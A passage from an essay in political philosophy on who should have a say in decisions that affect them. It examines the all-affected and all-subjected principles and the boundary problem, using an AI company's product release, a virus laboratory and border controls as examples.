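Chantal Mouffe, a Belgian political theorist, objects to the search for consensus. In a 1999 article that Cohen and Suzor quote, she argued that a consensus always "entails some form of exclusion". People reach it by treating some positions as unreasonable, and once everyone is said to agree, it is hard to see that anyone lost. Mouffe would rather keep the conflict visible and have opponents treat each other as adversaries with a right to defend their views. "Always" seems too strong, since two neighbours can agree where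 to put a fence without excluding anybody. But the objection is serious for a company that announces a consensus among its staff, because the announcement may leave out the people who gave up arguing and the people nobody asked.

Manin's kind of debate is less vulnerable to this objection, since it ends in a vote with an identifiable losing side. He also saw that agreement can be produced more violently, by expelling those who disagree. In 1789 the French revolutionary writer Sieyès identified the Third Estate, roughly the commoners, with the entire nation. As Niesen recounts, Manin thought this helped to legitimise the Jacobins' later exclusions. They suppressed dissent and narrowed the demos at the same time, by removing aristocrats and priests from assemblies and offices and treating dissenters as enemies.

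### What it would take to contest a company's decisions

Cohen and Suzor try to turn openness into institutions. They propose three conditions that people outside an AI company would need in order to contest its decisions: the capacity to organise, a separation of powers, and independent information. They do not claim the list is complete.

The capacity to organise matters because most existing procedures deal with individual complaints. A user can often appeal when a platform removes her post, but she and others like her usually have no formal way to challenge the rule behind the removal. Class actions need a recognised legal claim and proof that the company caused the harm, which is difficult when the harm is new. Cohen and Suzor also describe how much pressure it took to expose Australia's "robodebt" scheme, a government programme that used automation to raise unlawful debts against welfare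 recipients. Few of those recipients could have applied that pressure alone. It came from direct complaints, a social media campaign, a whistleblower, press coverage, class actions, an ombudsman and several Senate inquiries, before a royal commission reported on the scheme in 2023.

Separation of powers means that people other than a company's leaders can check those leaders and cannot easily be dismissed for doing so. Axon, which makes Tasers, did not consult its ethics board about developing Taser-equipped drones for schools, and many of the board's members resigned. They were allowed to object but could not stop the plan. OpenAI's non-profit board did have formal power, and used it in 2023 to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Staff and investors forced his return, and most of the board then resigned. Cohen and Suzor point out that the board never gave staff and investors clear and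 persuasive reasons, and suggest that a body that can simply remove another has little formal incentive to explain itself. They would prefer many partly independent bodies that check one another, such as auditors, safety staff with professional duties, and government customers. The OpenAI case also shows that a challenge can succeed without including those affected, since the people who reversed the board's decision were mostly employees and financial partners.

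Without independent information, outsiders must rely on what the company chooses to disclose. Cohen and Suzor suggest auditors who sell the company no other services, public databases where people can report incidents, and rights of access modelled on freedom-of-information laws. A database could also help people with similar complaints find one another. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, have done this through a site for reviewing bad requests.

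These conditions would supply much of what Rawls leaves to the good faith of officials, but they include no direct equivalent of his conscientious reply. Cohen and Suzor rely on organised groups and rival bodies to pressure a company into responding. That may be more realistic, but their article is a proposal and doesn't test whether the conditions would produce better answers. Relying on organised pressure would also favour people who can organise. Bookkeepers in one country might form an association within months, while people who do the same work informally in twenty countries might never find each other.

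The conditions also don't determine who should be able to use them. Cohen and Suzor define "public stakeholders" as people and groups outside an AI firm who are affected by its products, depend on them or have an interest in them. They say different decisions should be open to different publics, and to different degrees. The bookkeeper would qualify because the release affects her. But a manager might think the bookkeeper has no more claim to contest the release than a shopkeeper has to contest the opening of a rival shop. That manager would want to know why being affected is enough.

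## Why should being affected by a decision give anyone a say in it?

A shopkeeper may lose his livelihood when a new shop takes his customers, but few people think he should have had a vote on whether the new shop could open. When a factory poisons a river, many people think those downstream should have had some say in how it operates, even if they live across a border. The all-affected principle fits the river case better than the shop case. Its defenders need to explain why being affected gives people a claim to a say, and then either accept the shopkeeper's claim or explain why he is an exception.

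### From Roman guardians to modern voters

The principle's defenders often trace it to a maxim of Roman law, *quod omnes tangit*, "what touches all must be approved by all". In the emperor Justinian's sixth-century law code, the maxim applied to a narrow case. Liberty Matters' *Magna Carta* (2015) explains that when several guardians shared responsibility for a child or a person with a disability, a court had to summon all of them before it could end the arrangement. Fung and Gray quote a version that refers to what touches all "similarly", which suits guardians who held the same office. The maxim protected people who already shared authority from losing it without a hearing, but it gave no say to the child, who had the most at stake.

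Medieval lawyers took the maxim much further. *Constitutionalism and Consent* (Nederman 2024), a lecture on the philosopher William of Ockham, notes that it became common in political and legal writing. Lawyers used it to argue that representatives in early parliaments could bind the people they represented. Liberty Matters argues that the lawyers saw a general idea of due process in the guardianship rule and applied it to new cases, though it concedes that a cynic would call this an artificial stretch. But the lawyers were using the maxim to make decisions binding as well as to give people power, since a town whose representatives had consented to a decision could no longer easily deny that the decision bound it.

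Many scholars credit the modern version of this principle to Robert Dahl, who proposed in 1970 that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have a right to participate in that government. According to Fung and Gray, he thought this was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, and he saw it reflected in the slogan "No taxation without representation". But he almost immediately raised a doubt, recalling a friend in Latin America who had suggested, half seriously, that his people should vote in United States elections because the results affected his country so profoundly.

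The principle's long history gives it less support than one might expect. The guardians had a claim to a say because they shared an office, and the medieval towns had one because a parliament was about to bind them. Dahl's friend could appeal only to the effects on his country, so he needed an argument that neither Justinian nor the medieval lawyers gave.

### Agreement that people could give

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas defended a similar-sounding principle, that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could accept it in a rational discussion. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, points out that this test concerns hypothetical agreement. It doesn't require anyone to have actually accepted the norm or to have a right to reject it.

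A manager at the company with the new technology could apply Habermas's test alone. She might list everyone the release would affect, imagine their best objections, and conclude that they could all accept the release if the company compensated people who lost their trades. Even if her reasoning were faultless, the bookkeeper abroad would have had no say, just as a patient who would have agreed to an operation has not agreed to it. The test can also cover people who can't take part, such as those not yet born. Lagerspetz thinks the all-affected principle can't cover them, because it gives people a right to act politically and they can't act.

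Habermas wanted real public debate, and he gave citizens rights to take part in making their laws. But those rights belong only to citizens, and he needed further arguments to justify them.

### The search for a ground

The political theorists Andreas Bengtson and Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen make the most direct challenge to the principle in *Why the all-affected principle is groundless* (2021). They ask why being affected by a decision should entitle someone to be included in it. They take three possible reasons from the literature: protecting interests, self-government and welfare. They add two more, equal relations and fairness, and reject all five. In a separate paper, *The Boundary Problem and the Value of Democracy*, they explain why it matters which reason one accepts. Someone who values democracy for the discussion it fosters has little reason to include future generations, who can't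 take part, while someone who values it for distributing things fairly may have a good reason to include them if the living have duties to them.

The most natural reason is that people need a say to protect their interests. Bengtson's doctoral thesis *Who Should Decide?* (2020) sets out the argument in two steps. If a democratic decision affects a person's interests, she has an opportunity to protect them if and only if she is included in making it. She is entitled to that opportunity, so she is entitled to be included.

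"If and only if" is a demanding condition. The bookkeeper might protect her interests without a vote, through a court, a trade union, or a government that negotiates for her. She might also have a vote and still fail to protect them. With four billion voters, the chance of her vote breaking a tie would be about 1 in 80,000 even if everyone else voted by coin toss, and almost zero if opinion leaned slightly one way.

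Defenders can reply that inclusion covers more than voting. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*, even counts being represented by an advocacy group and being able to leave as forms of inclusion. By that standard, a union that bargains for the bookkeeper includes her. Boudou, in *In Defense of the All-Affected Principle*, narrows the interests that count. He distinguishes them from mere wants and gives priority to basic ones such as security, health and education. He aims to let people act on the consequences of other people's decisions, without necessarily giving all of them a vote. These replies make the argument from interests much more plausible, but they give up the claim that everyone affected needs a vote.

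A more ambitious argument is that people are entitled to govern themselves, and that they do so only if they take part in the decisions that affect them. Bengtson's thesis gives three objections. The first uses a case that the philosopher Joanne Lau calls voting in bad faith, in which someone votes without intending to accept the result. Even if this person governs herself, it isn't because she votes.

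Another objection, from Daniel Viehoff, is that extending democratic authority can leave a person with less control over her own life. Suppose a town of ten thousand starts voting on what everyone eats for dinner. Each resident gains a tiny share of control over thousands of other people's dinners and loses nearly all control over her own.

A defender might say that the group governs itself, even if no single member does. Bengtson replies that the group would presumably still govern itself if it left out any one person, so the group's self-government cannot explain why that person must be included.

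Viehoff's objection is persuasive about dinner but much less so about the company's release. The bookkeeper never controlled the release, so a vote on it would take control from the company, not from her. Warren starts from cases like this, in which people depend on one another and are vulnerable to decisions they did not make. But the bookkeeper's share would still be tiny, and the objection about leaving out one person still applies. It also applies to ordinary elections, since France would govern itself equally well if it lost one voter's ballot. Bengtson accepts something close to this. He thinks the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to people whom a decision coerces or commands, fails for the same reason. His conclusion is about the right to vote, however, and the objections might not defeat a right to be heard.

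The welfare argument holds that including each person a decision affects maximises utility, and that utility should be maximised. As Bengtson states it, the first premise covers every such person, so a single exception refutes it, and exceptions are easy to find. If the bookkeeper's vote would not change the result, including her might add nothing except the work of counting it. A defender could make the weaker claim that wide participation usually leads to better decisions. That may well be true, but it supports only a rule of thumb, which doesn't entitle any particular person to a say.

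The ideal of relating as equals might explain why exclusion can wrong someone even when her vote would change nothing. If everyone else in a village may vote and one woman may not, the rule treats her as an inferior. Bengtson thinks this idea can help determine who belongs to the demos, but it doesn't lead to the all-affected principle. He concludes that people not yet born should not be included in today's decisions about climate policy, however much those decisions will affect them, because they do not stand in the relevant social relation to people alive now. A decision can affect complete strangers, so it may affect far more people than need to relate to one another as equals.

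Some defenders therefore appeal to the relationship between those who decide and those affected. Fung and Gray summarize Gray's own chapter as arguing that influence should track power, so that people can resist domination and stop others from substituting their own judgment. This is a good reason to give people a say, but it depends on domination, and a decision can affect people badly without dominating them. Miklosi (2012), in *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests*, similarly argues that arguments for global democracy fail to specify what is supposed to be wrong with being affected.

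One version of fairness, the last of the five grounds, requires the company to treat people in similar positions alike. If it lets its employees influence the release, it should give the same chance to outsiders with as much at stake. But the company could also meet this requirement by consulting nobody, so this kind of fairness doesn't by itself show that anyone should have a say.

Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen conclude that people should withhold belief in the all-affected principle, look for a ground that nobody has yet identified, or do both. This is reasonable if the principle must rest on a single reason that gives everyone affected a right to vote. Warren makes a weaker claim, which he restated after their critique in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*. In his view, the effects that matter are those on people's essential interests in governing their own lives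 and developing their abilities, and the appropriate kind of influence varies with the case. This version is easier to defend, but it treats being affected mainly as a sign that one of those interests is at stake.

### Suitors and job candidates

Robert Nozick gave the best-known counterexample in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Four men propose to the same woman. Her answer will affect all of them deeply, but nobody would suggest that the five of them should vote on whom she marries. Valentini makes the same point with the candidates for the assistant professorship. They may have more at stake than anyone in the department, yet it would be absurd to put them on the hiring committee.

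Defenders usually reply that the principle distributes influence only over what people's rights leave open. A woman has a right to choose her husband, and a university has a right to choose its staff. This reply gives the correct answer in both cases, but only because the rights already decide them.

Valentini doubts that the principle explains much even after the university has ruled out the candidates. The principle seems to favour a vote of the whole department, but she thinks a committee can be just as reasonable. She argues that where such a vote is best, it is best because it serves the university's purposes in that setting, and the principle only happens to support the same result.

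Warren tries to make the limit less arbitrary by deriving it from the same value as the principle. If democracy matters because it lets people govern their own lives, allowing suitors to choose a woman's husband would defeat its purpose. This argument handles the marriage case well. The case of the job candidates is harder, since a career can greatly affect how a person's life develops, and the department is not choosing how any of its members will live. Warren could answer that influence should suit the interest at stake. The candidates might have a right to an impartial assessment, and to complain if they do not get one, without having seats on the committee.

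Someone also has to settle what the rights are. Nobody seriously disputes a woman's right to refuse a proposal, but neighbours may dispute whether a landowner can drain a marsh that keeps their wells full, and people disagree about whether owning a technology includes a right to release it on the whole world. If the owner settles the matter, he judges his own case. If everyone with an interest in the answer settles it, the all-affected principle applies again, and the disputed right can't be used to limit who takes part. If a legislature settles it, someone has to decide who may vote for the legislature.

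*The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered* (Hultin Rosenberg, 2020) offers a version of the principle for states that avoids part of this difficulty. It would include everyone affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the legal authority and capacity to take. This version is more precise, but it takes the state's legal authority for granted, which may be what people are disputing.

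Valentini has two doubts about the argument that respect for people requires letting them help settle any disputed right that others will enforce against them. She discusses it in connection with coercion, and asks why coercion should be special when other effects can also drastically reduce a person's options. She also asks how taking part preserves the autonomy of people who lose the vote and must then obey a law that they think gets their rights wrong. Valentini thinks participation is more likely to express equal status and give people a sense that the institutions are theirs, and she weighs these benefits against others, such as stability and respect for fundamental rights.

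The rights-limited principle is still useful, but how useful depends on a theory of rights that it does not supply. If owners may do almost anything with their property short of force and fraud, as libertarians tend to think, other people have little left to decide. If property rights are narrower, people can help to make the general rules without having a say in each decision under them. The shopkeeper had no vote on whether his rival could open, but he could vote for the councillors who decide where shops may open, and that may be all the say he was owed. The bookkeeper has no such say, because the rules for the company come from a country where she cannot vote.

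### Having a say and being taken into account

Some of the principle's appeal may come from a weaker claim, that decision-makers should consider the interests of everyone their decision affects. Valentini finds this more plausible than the claim that they should all take part in the decision. For example, a woman who turns down a suitor should be sensitive to his feelings, although he has no say in her decision. In *The All-Affected Principle and Global Political Legitimacy*, Macdonald similarly distinguishes a principle for distributing political power from an ethical principle about what powerful people should consider.

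The company could consider the bookkeeper's interests without giving her a say. It might pay economists to study what the release would do to bookkeepers, delay it a year so they could retrain, and set up a generous fund for those who lost work. She might do better this way than if she had voted and lost. But the company would still have decided how much her trade mattered, and she would have had no chance to correct it. A vote wouldn't guarantee consideration either, since the people who outvoted her may never have thought about bookkeepers.

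Bengtson's thesis discusses paternalism using an example from the philosopher Daniel Groll. Bob needs surgery but doesn't want it, and his doctor treats his wishes as one consideration among several in working out what would be good for him. Groll thinks she disrespects Bob's will even if she ends up doing what he wants, because she should have treated his refusal as decisive. In the bookkeeper's case, nobody's wishes can be decisive for everyone, because the release affects billions of people who disagree about it, while the operation concerns Bob's own body. The example supports the view that having your wishes considered is no substitute for having a say, but it doesn't show how much of a say the bookkeeper should have.

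The proposed grounds support these two claims to different degrees. If the aim is to protect people's interests or increase their welfare, a conscientious and well-informed decision-maker could in principle achieve it without asking anyone. People would need a say mainly because such decision-makers are hard to find. Self-government and equal relations are better reasons for giving people a say, because someone who considers their interests generously is still deciding for them.

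There are also limits to how far decision-makers should consider the interests of those affected. Valentini argues that a hiring committee should treat candidates professionally and fairly but should not otherwise weigh their interests, because weighing them would defeat the purpose of hiring. A committee that gave the job to whoever needed it most would make this mistake.

The difference between having one's interests considered and having a say is not always clear. Fung and Gray count a legal duty to review a decision's effects on people as a weak, passive form of influence. Their view is most convincing when those people can enforce the duty. The bookkeeper would have some influence if she could ask a court to stop the release until the company had studied its effects on her trade. It is hard to see what influence she would have if only the managers could judge whether they had done enough.

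Lagerspetz, who works in Finland, accepts that the United States government's decisions may affect him more than those of his own government. He thinks this gives him no right to take part in American politics, although it may oblige the American government to take his interests into account somehow. But he thinks that in most contexts a significant effect on someone's life creates a presumptive right to be heard. This might be a right to be consulted, to complain, to appeal, or sometimes to demand that decision-makers think again. Companies, hospitals and universities often give people such rights without giving them equal votes. In his view, equal votes make sense only within a modern state.

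A right of this kind would give the bookkeeper a hearing, and therefore some say, but not a vote. Lagerspetz adds that even this right is plausible only if there is some way to limit Robert Goodin's reading of the principle, on which almost everyone counts as affected by almost everything.

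## Who counts as affected?

Giving a say to everyone a decision affects requires identifying them beforehand. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (Goodin 2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin argues that this is impossible if "affected" means actually affected, because the effects depend on what the voters decide. He therefore concludes that the vote should go to everyone the decision could possibly affect, which is nearly everyone in the world.

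### From two villages to the whole world

Goodin argues that electorates should follow people's interests directly. Countries usually group voters by shared territory or history, and Goodin thinks the best reason for this is that these people's actions affect one another. But neighbours may have little to do with each other, and a government's fishing quota affects foreign fishermen even though it binds only its own.

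A council can't choose who votes on a decision by looking at whom the outcome affects, because the outcome depends on who votes. Suppose the council can spend a grant either on a ferry for an island village or on drains for a hill village. If only the islanders vote, they will choose the ferry, only their lives will change, and it will seem that the right people voted. The same would be true if only the hill villagers voted and chose the drains.

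Goodin would include everyone whose position would change under any of the possible outcomes, compared with how things stand now. Both villages would then vote. But someone also limited the options to a ferry and drains. The council could have built a school, or sent the money to people in a famine abroad, and those people had an interest in which proposals it considered. As Lagerspetz points out, almost any dollar or hour of work could go to some other use. If everyone with an interest in the agenda may help to set it, the electorate for the villages' grant is the whole world. Goodin accepts this, writing that the ideal would mean "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere".

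Lagerspetz objects that the principle then no longer serves its purpose. It appealed to people because they wanted to know which group should decide which question, but it now assigns village drains and the ozone layer to the same group. Goodin admits that a world electorate is impractical and looks for the nearest workable arrangement. But that arrangement is not necessarily the largest group that could feasibly vote. If it would be a bad idea for the world to decide about the drains, it may be a bad idea for the nation to decide about them too, for the same reasons.

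Including too many people can also harm those with something at stake. Lagerspetz imagines a decision that affects a thousand people, in which a million others may also vote. Goodin thinks this does no damage, since people with no interest in the matter will vote at random and cancel each other out. But random votes rarely cancel exactly, and a unanimous thousand would still lose about 16 per cent of the time. If just 50.1 per cent of the million leaned the other way, the thousand would usually lose. Lagerspetz expects real voters to lean, because they vote on old prejudices, mistaken ideas of their interests, and dislike of how other people live.

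The strict version of the principle avoids this by giving a say only to those affected, but it excludes some people who seem entitled to vote. A citizen too old for military service might have no vote on conscription, even though the government conscripts soldiers in his name. Lagerspetz thinks such a person has a claim as a citizen, however little the law changes his life. If that is right, being affected can't be the only ground for having a say.

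### Having something at stake

In *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* (2018), the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius attributes the circle in Goodin's argument to a mistake about what it means to be affected. He is replying to David Miller, who raised the same difficulty. Suppose one policy would give group X a benefit of 10 and group Y a loss of 10, while another would give X a benefit of 5 and leave Y as it is. Miller measures effects against the present situation, so on his account Y is affected only if the first policy wins. Arrhenius compares the options with each other, so Y has 10 units at stake whichever policy wins, and anyone can see this before the vote.

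This removes the circularity, since both villages have a stake in the choice between a ferry and drains. Arrhenius also declines to extend inclusion to the whole world. He would include people with a stake in the choice the council faces, and leave out those who would have had a stake only in a different choice.

But his definition gives a lot of power to whoever draws up the options. Suppose the company's managers ask only whether to release their product in January or June. The bookkeeper may lose her trade either way, and if the date makes no difference to her, she has nothing at stake until they add the option of not releasing it. Arrhenius counts control over the agenda as a form of influence, so he could say that drawing up the options is itself a decision in which she has an interest. That seems right, but the same step led Goodin to include everyone.

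A reasonable compromise is to count only the options that decision-makers could realistically take. The company could easily keep its product off the market, whereas a village council was never likely to send its grant abroad. This keeps most electorates small, but someone has to judge which options are realistic, and a rich government has many realistic options.

Arrhenius also needs a measure of which gains and losses count. A man may be so disgusted by his neighbour's books that it ruins his life, but he should have no power over what the neighbour reads. Physical distance is no guide either. Arrhenius points out that the school curriculum in Waco, Texas, is no business of Icelanders, but the teachers' hair spray might be if it destroys the ozone layer. (Being legally bound may belong on the same list of effects: Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, suggest treating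 the all-subjected principle as part of the all-affected principle.)

Icelanders would have a say about the hair spray but not the curriculum, so every decision would need its own electorate. Dahl and Frederick Whelan, who wrote a pioneering 1983 article on the boundary problem, saw this as a serious practical difficulty. Arrhenius agrees that the principle would be unworkable as a procedure, but defends it as an ideal for judging procedures, much as a utilitarian can judge laws by how much happiness they produce without calculating the happiness in every choice. This defence is fair if people can tell which of two electorates comes closer to the ideal.

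### One laboratory, three electorates

Probability might help to distinguish between the people a decision could affect. Suppose a country is deciding whether to build a laboratory to study dangerous viruses. Building it is certain to disrupt the lives of 1,000 neighbours. There is a 10 per cent chance that its waste will contaminate the water of a million people downstream, and a one-in-a-million chance that a virus will escape and reach all 8 billion people. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that everyone affected would lose the same amount.

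Suppose people vote on whether to open a laboratory. If only those who are actually affected may vote, the electorate is the 1,000 neighbours if all goes well, about a million people if the water is contaminated, and everyone if a virus escapes. Nobody will know which until the laboratory has run for decades. If everyone who might be affected may vote, the electorate includes all 8 billion people from the start. If all votes count equally, the neighbours would have one eight-millionth of the total.

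People who are probably affected are harder to define. A cut-off of a 50 per cent chance of being affected would include only the neighbours, while a 5 per cent cut-off would add the million people downstream. There is no obvious reason to choose one cut-off over another, and builders could exploit any of them. If the country built ten small laboratories, each with a 1 per cent chance of contaminating the water, none would reach the 5 per cent cut-off, although the total risk to the people downstream would be almost the same.

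Arrhenius suggests adjusting people's influence to the probability that their interests are at stake. One simple way to do this is to multiply each person's vote by that probability:

| Group | People | Chance of being affected | Weighted votes | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | 1,000 | Certain | 1,000 | 1% |
| People downstream | 1 million | 10% | 100,000 | 92% |
| Everyone else | 8 billion | One in a million | 8,000 | 7% |

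Arrhenius says that with such an adjustment, the vast majority of people would have little or no influence on most decisions. This is true of each person individually, since someone on another continent would have a millionth of a vote. But there are so many such people that together they would outweigh the neighbours eight to one and control the result, although they will most likely never notice the laboratory.

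This is defensible, since on average the laboratory would harm 100,000 people downstream and only 1,000 next door. But anyone who thinks a certain loss gives a stronger claim than a one-in-ten chance of the same loss will want to give the neighbours more. (Whether people who stand to lose more should also have more votes is a separate question.)

The result is also very sensitive to the estimated chance of a virus escaping, which nobody can measure well. If that chance were one in 10,000, everyone else would have 800,000 weighted votes, or about 89 per cent of the total, and control of the decision would shift from the river valley to the rest of the world.

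### Who draws up the list?

Whelan argues that the all-affected principle does not solve the boundary problem, because a vote on who is affected would need voters too. Arrhenius replies that we can establish who is affected without a vote, by working out which effects matter and what each option would do. Similarly, he notes, no utilitarian thinks that the utilitarian principle should determine what well-being is.

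This answers the charge that the principle is logically impossible, but someone must still have the authority to act on the results of the investigation, as Arrhenius's own example shows. Sweden's parliament controlled the choice of site for the Barsebäck nuclear power plant, which stood on the Swedish coast across the water from Copenhagen, within 40 kilometres of the whole city. Danes could lobby Swedish politicians, but had hardly any democratic influence over where the plant went, how Sweden regulated it or when it would close.

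Suppose Danish engineers had thought an accident was a hundred times more likely than Swedish engineers did. Under a principle that adjusts influence to probability, the Danes' share of the decision would depend on whose estimate was used. If the Swedish parliament chose the estimate, it would be judging its own case. A joint panel would be fairer, but the two governments would first have to agree to set it up, and they would probably represent only their own citizens. Arrhenius considers having everyone in the world decide, in a single vote, what should count as being affected. He admits this is impossible and offers it only as an ideal to approximate.

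Lagerspetz doubts that a neutral starting point exists, because political institutions create and shape people's interests. A fisherman's interest in a quota, for instance, depends partly on laws about who may fish where. Lagerspetz is right about many economic interests, but his point applies less to Barsebäck, because a Dane would have an interest in avoiding radioactive fallout whatever laws Denmark or Sweden had passed.

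### Goodin's fallback options

Since a world electorate is out of reach, Goodin considers limiting what electorates may decide. If a country's voters had power only over matters in which they had a direct interest, outsiders would need a vote less. He also thinks that respect for privacy must limit democracy, because people's personal lives and the internal running of businesses cannot be decided by everyone they might affect. In *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) argues that even in an ideal world there should be limits on what people may vote on, though none on who may vote.

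Such limits are useful where a decision-maker can avoid harming outsiders. But the country with the laboratory cannot promise that no virus will ever escape. The company might say that releasing a product is an internal business matter, but the bookkeeper disputes that claim.

Goodin also suggests using international law to compensate outsiders for the effects of decisions in which they had no vote. This could work well if the laboratory's waste contaminated a river across the border, since a court could estimate the cost of clean water and order the country to pay. It would work badly after a pandemic, when the money would come too late for the dead and the country that owed it might be too damaged to pay. The prospect of paying might make a decision-maker more careful, but compensation, like the company's fund for people who lost work, doesn't give those affected a say in the decision.

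### When a decision reaches everyone

Much of this difficulty disappears if a decision is certain to affect every living person. If the company's release will do that, the actually, probably and possibly affected are the same people, at least among those now alive. Goodin's circle does no harm, because everyone has something at stake whether or not the company goes ahead. There is also no unaffected majority to outvote those affected.

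The bookkeeper also doesn't have to accept that everyone should vote on everything. Goodin's conclusion seems absurd because it would give her a vote on drains in a village she has never heard of. She claims a say in the release because of what it will do to her, and billions of other people can make a similar claim. Lagerspetz observes that even the strongest supporters of world government would use it only for a few important global issues. A decision that greatly changes everyone's life is a good candidate.

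People would still disagree about degree. The bookkeeper may lose her trade because of the release, while a shopkeeper may save a few cents on each invoice, and both count as affected. A trivial effect can reach the whole world, so reach alone doesn't make a decision important. People would also disagree about risk. Even those who expect the product to affect everyone may disagree about whether it will make most people richer or put them out of work. A list of everyone now alive also leaves out the people who will be born later.

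### People not yet born

People who live centuries from now may have to deal with today's nuclear waste, but they can't vote on where to bury it. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy* (2007), presents this problem as an argument against the principle that everyone affected by a decision should take part in it. Political decisions affect future people, who cannot take part, so the principle must be wrong, or at least utopian. Tännsjö thinks it might be better to include nobody than to include only those who are able to take part, because including only some of the affected may bias the decision in their favour.

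The usual proposal for including future people is to appoint proxies. Philosophers have proposed since the 1980s that legislatures reserve seats for representatives of future generations, and Lawrence and Reder (2025) examine how proxies might work at the international level. Tännsjö objects that future people cannot hold such representatives responsible. Lagerspetz adds that they cannot authorise them either, though he accepts that proxies might improve decisions. Parents also speak for small children who never authorised them, but those children can later complain to their parents in person.

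A deeper problem is that the decision may determine who will exist. Each person grows from one particular egg and sperm, so a couple who conceives a month later will have a different child. A large policy changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought it plausible that, three centuries after a community chose between two such policies, nobody living there would have been born under the other policy.

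Tännsjö concludes that political decisions don't affect people in the distant future, in the ordinary sense of "affect". Suppose a government buries its waste carelessly, and people many generations later have poorer lives because of it, though still lives worth living. If the government had been careful, other people would have lived instead, so the careless policy didn't make the people who do live worse off. Tännsjö still believes the policy is wrong, but he thinks explaining why requires a moral theory that allows an act to be wrong without wronging anyone in particular.

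This saves the all-affected principle by making it irrelevant to the distant future. The argument makes less difference in the near term, since a child born six months after the vote would have existed either way. One could also say that a decision harms people if it brings them into existence below a certain standard of living. Tännsjö mentions this possibility but regards it as a revision of ordinary language. This definition would count victims of the waste as affected, but only those whose lives fell below the standard.

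In a chapter of Bowman's collection *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (2022), Arrhenius imagines that every possible future person has an ideal proxy, a guardian angel who votes for whatever is best for that person. Each vote is weighted in proportion to the person's stake. The result depends on whether existing can be better for someone than never existing.

If it can, the angels will vote to bring people with good lives into existence. Suppose one policy leads to a billion people with a welfare of 100 each, and another leads to 200 billion different people with a welfare of 1 each, just enough to make life worth living. The angels of the first group have 100 billion weighted votes and those of the second have 200 billion, so the second policy wins. Parfit gave the name "Repugnant Conclusion" to the view that such a population would be better. If the second group were large enough,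 its angels could also outvote everyone now alive.

If existence can't be better or worse than non-existence, anyone who would exist under only one of the policies has nothing at stake, and the angel voting for that person has no reason to vote either way. Almost everyone in the distant future is in this position, so the living would decide nearly everything. If existence can be better or worse, the angels could overrule the living. Philosophers have not settled which view is right.

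A real proxy, such as a commissioner with a right to be heard, would not have to count votes for possible people. But she would still have to choose between a policy that leads to fewer, happier people and one that leads to more people with worse lives, and no constituent could tell her which to prefer. Sometimes the living can avoid deciding for later generations. For example, if they store nuclear waste where people can still reach and move it, whoever is alive in a hundred years can decide what to do with it.

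## Is being subject to a decision a better test than being affected by it?

Other people's decisions change everyone's circumstances all the time, but only some of those people claim to rule anyone. Defenders of the all-subjected principle think coercing or commanding people must be justified to them, while merely affecting them need not be. A shopkeeper who loses customers to a rival can still cut his prices, sell something else or move. If the town council orders him to close at six and fines him when he doesn't, he may lose far less money, but the council has replaced his judgment about his opening hours with its own, and he can reasonably ask what gives it the right to do so.

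This explains why the shopkeeper has no vote on his rival's plans but should have one in council elections. It also accounts for Lagerspetz's citizen who is too old for conscription, since he must obey the same legislature as the conscripts.

The political theorist Arash Abizadeh bases the idea on personal autonomy. In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008), he follows Raz in holding that an autonomous person needs certain mental capacities, an adequate range of valuable options, and independence from the will of others. A flood or a new competitor may leave someone with too few options. Coercion may do so too, but it always takes away some independence, even when plenty of options remain.

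### Threats and commands

Valentini's *Who Should Decide?* distinguishes subjection by threat from subjection by command. A tax law involves both. A mugger makes threats but claims no authority, while a bishop may give commands he cannot enforce.

Valentini thinks neither kind of subjection always entitles people to a say. If a stranger insists on entering her flat, the police may force him to stay out, although he had no say in her decision to exclude him. A teacher claims authority over the exam she sets, but her pupils needn't help to write it. A defender of the subjection test could reply that the stranger is owed a say in the law of trespass, not in each decision to lock a door. The reply is good, but it relies on a prior view of who has a right to decide what. Defenders of the all-affected principle relied on the same kind of view in the case of the rejected suitors.

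Valentini also doubts that having a say is enough to make a command binding. Suppose a neighbourhood votes for an expensive scheme to beautify its streets. A resident who never wanted the scheme and did not vote does not seem to owe a contribution merely because he could have voted.

The principle also leaves open what subjected people are entitled to. In Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), Melissa Williams distinguishes a wide reading from a narrow one. On the wide reading, which she traces to Rousseau and Kant, people are free under a law only if they help make it as equals. On the narrow reading, they need only be able to contest laws that unjustifiably restrict their freedom. An arrested tourist could challenge the law under either reading, but only the wide one could give her a vote on it.

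### Do border controls coerce foreigners?

Many people prefer subjection to affectedness because it seems to keep the demos roughly the size of the state, but Abizadeh uses it to argue that the demos extends beyond the state. On Abizadeh's account, a democratic state must justify its coercion to everyone it coerces, through procedures in which they can take part. Its border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens, so foreigners are owed a say in how the state controls its borders. This doesn't mean that borders must be open, since citizens and foreigners might agree on restrictions together, or agree to leave the matter to citizens.

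The usual objection is that a people's right to govern itself includes deciding whom to admit. Abizadeh replies that this assumes an answer to the boundary problem, and that drawing the boundary already exercises power over those it excludes. He concludes that the demos is in principle unbounded.

Abizadeh's distinction between being subject to coercion and actually being coerced helps explain how the United States could subject a Zambian to coercion even if she has never thought of going there. A state subjects someone to coercion if it tells her it will penalise an act, in order to give her a reason not to do it, and she believes that it can and will carry out the threat and that she would be worse off if it did. It actually coerces her only if she refrains partly to avoid the penalty. Laws against murder subject everyone to coercion, including people who have never wanted to kill anybody.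 Abizadeh thinks a threat of physical force invades a person's independence whatever she planned to do.

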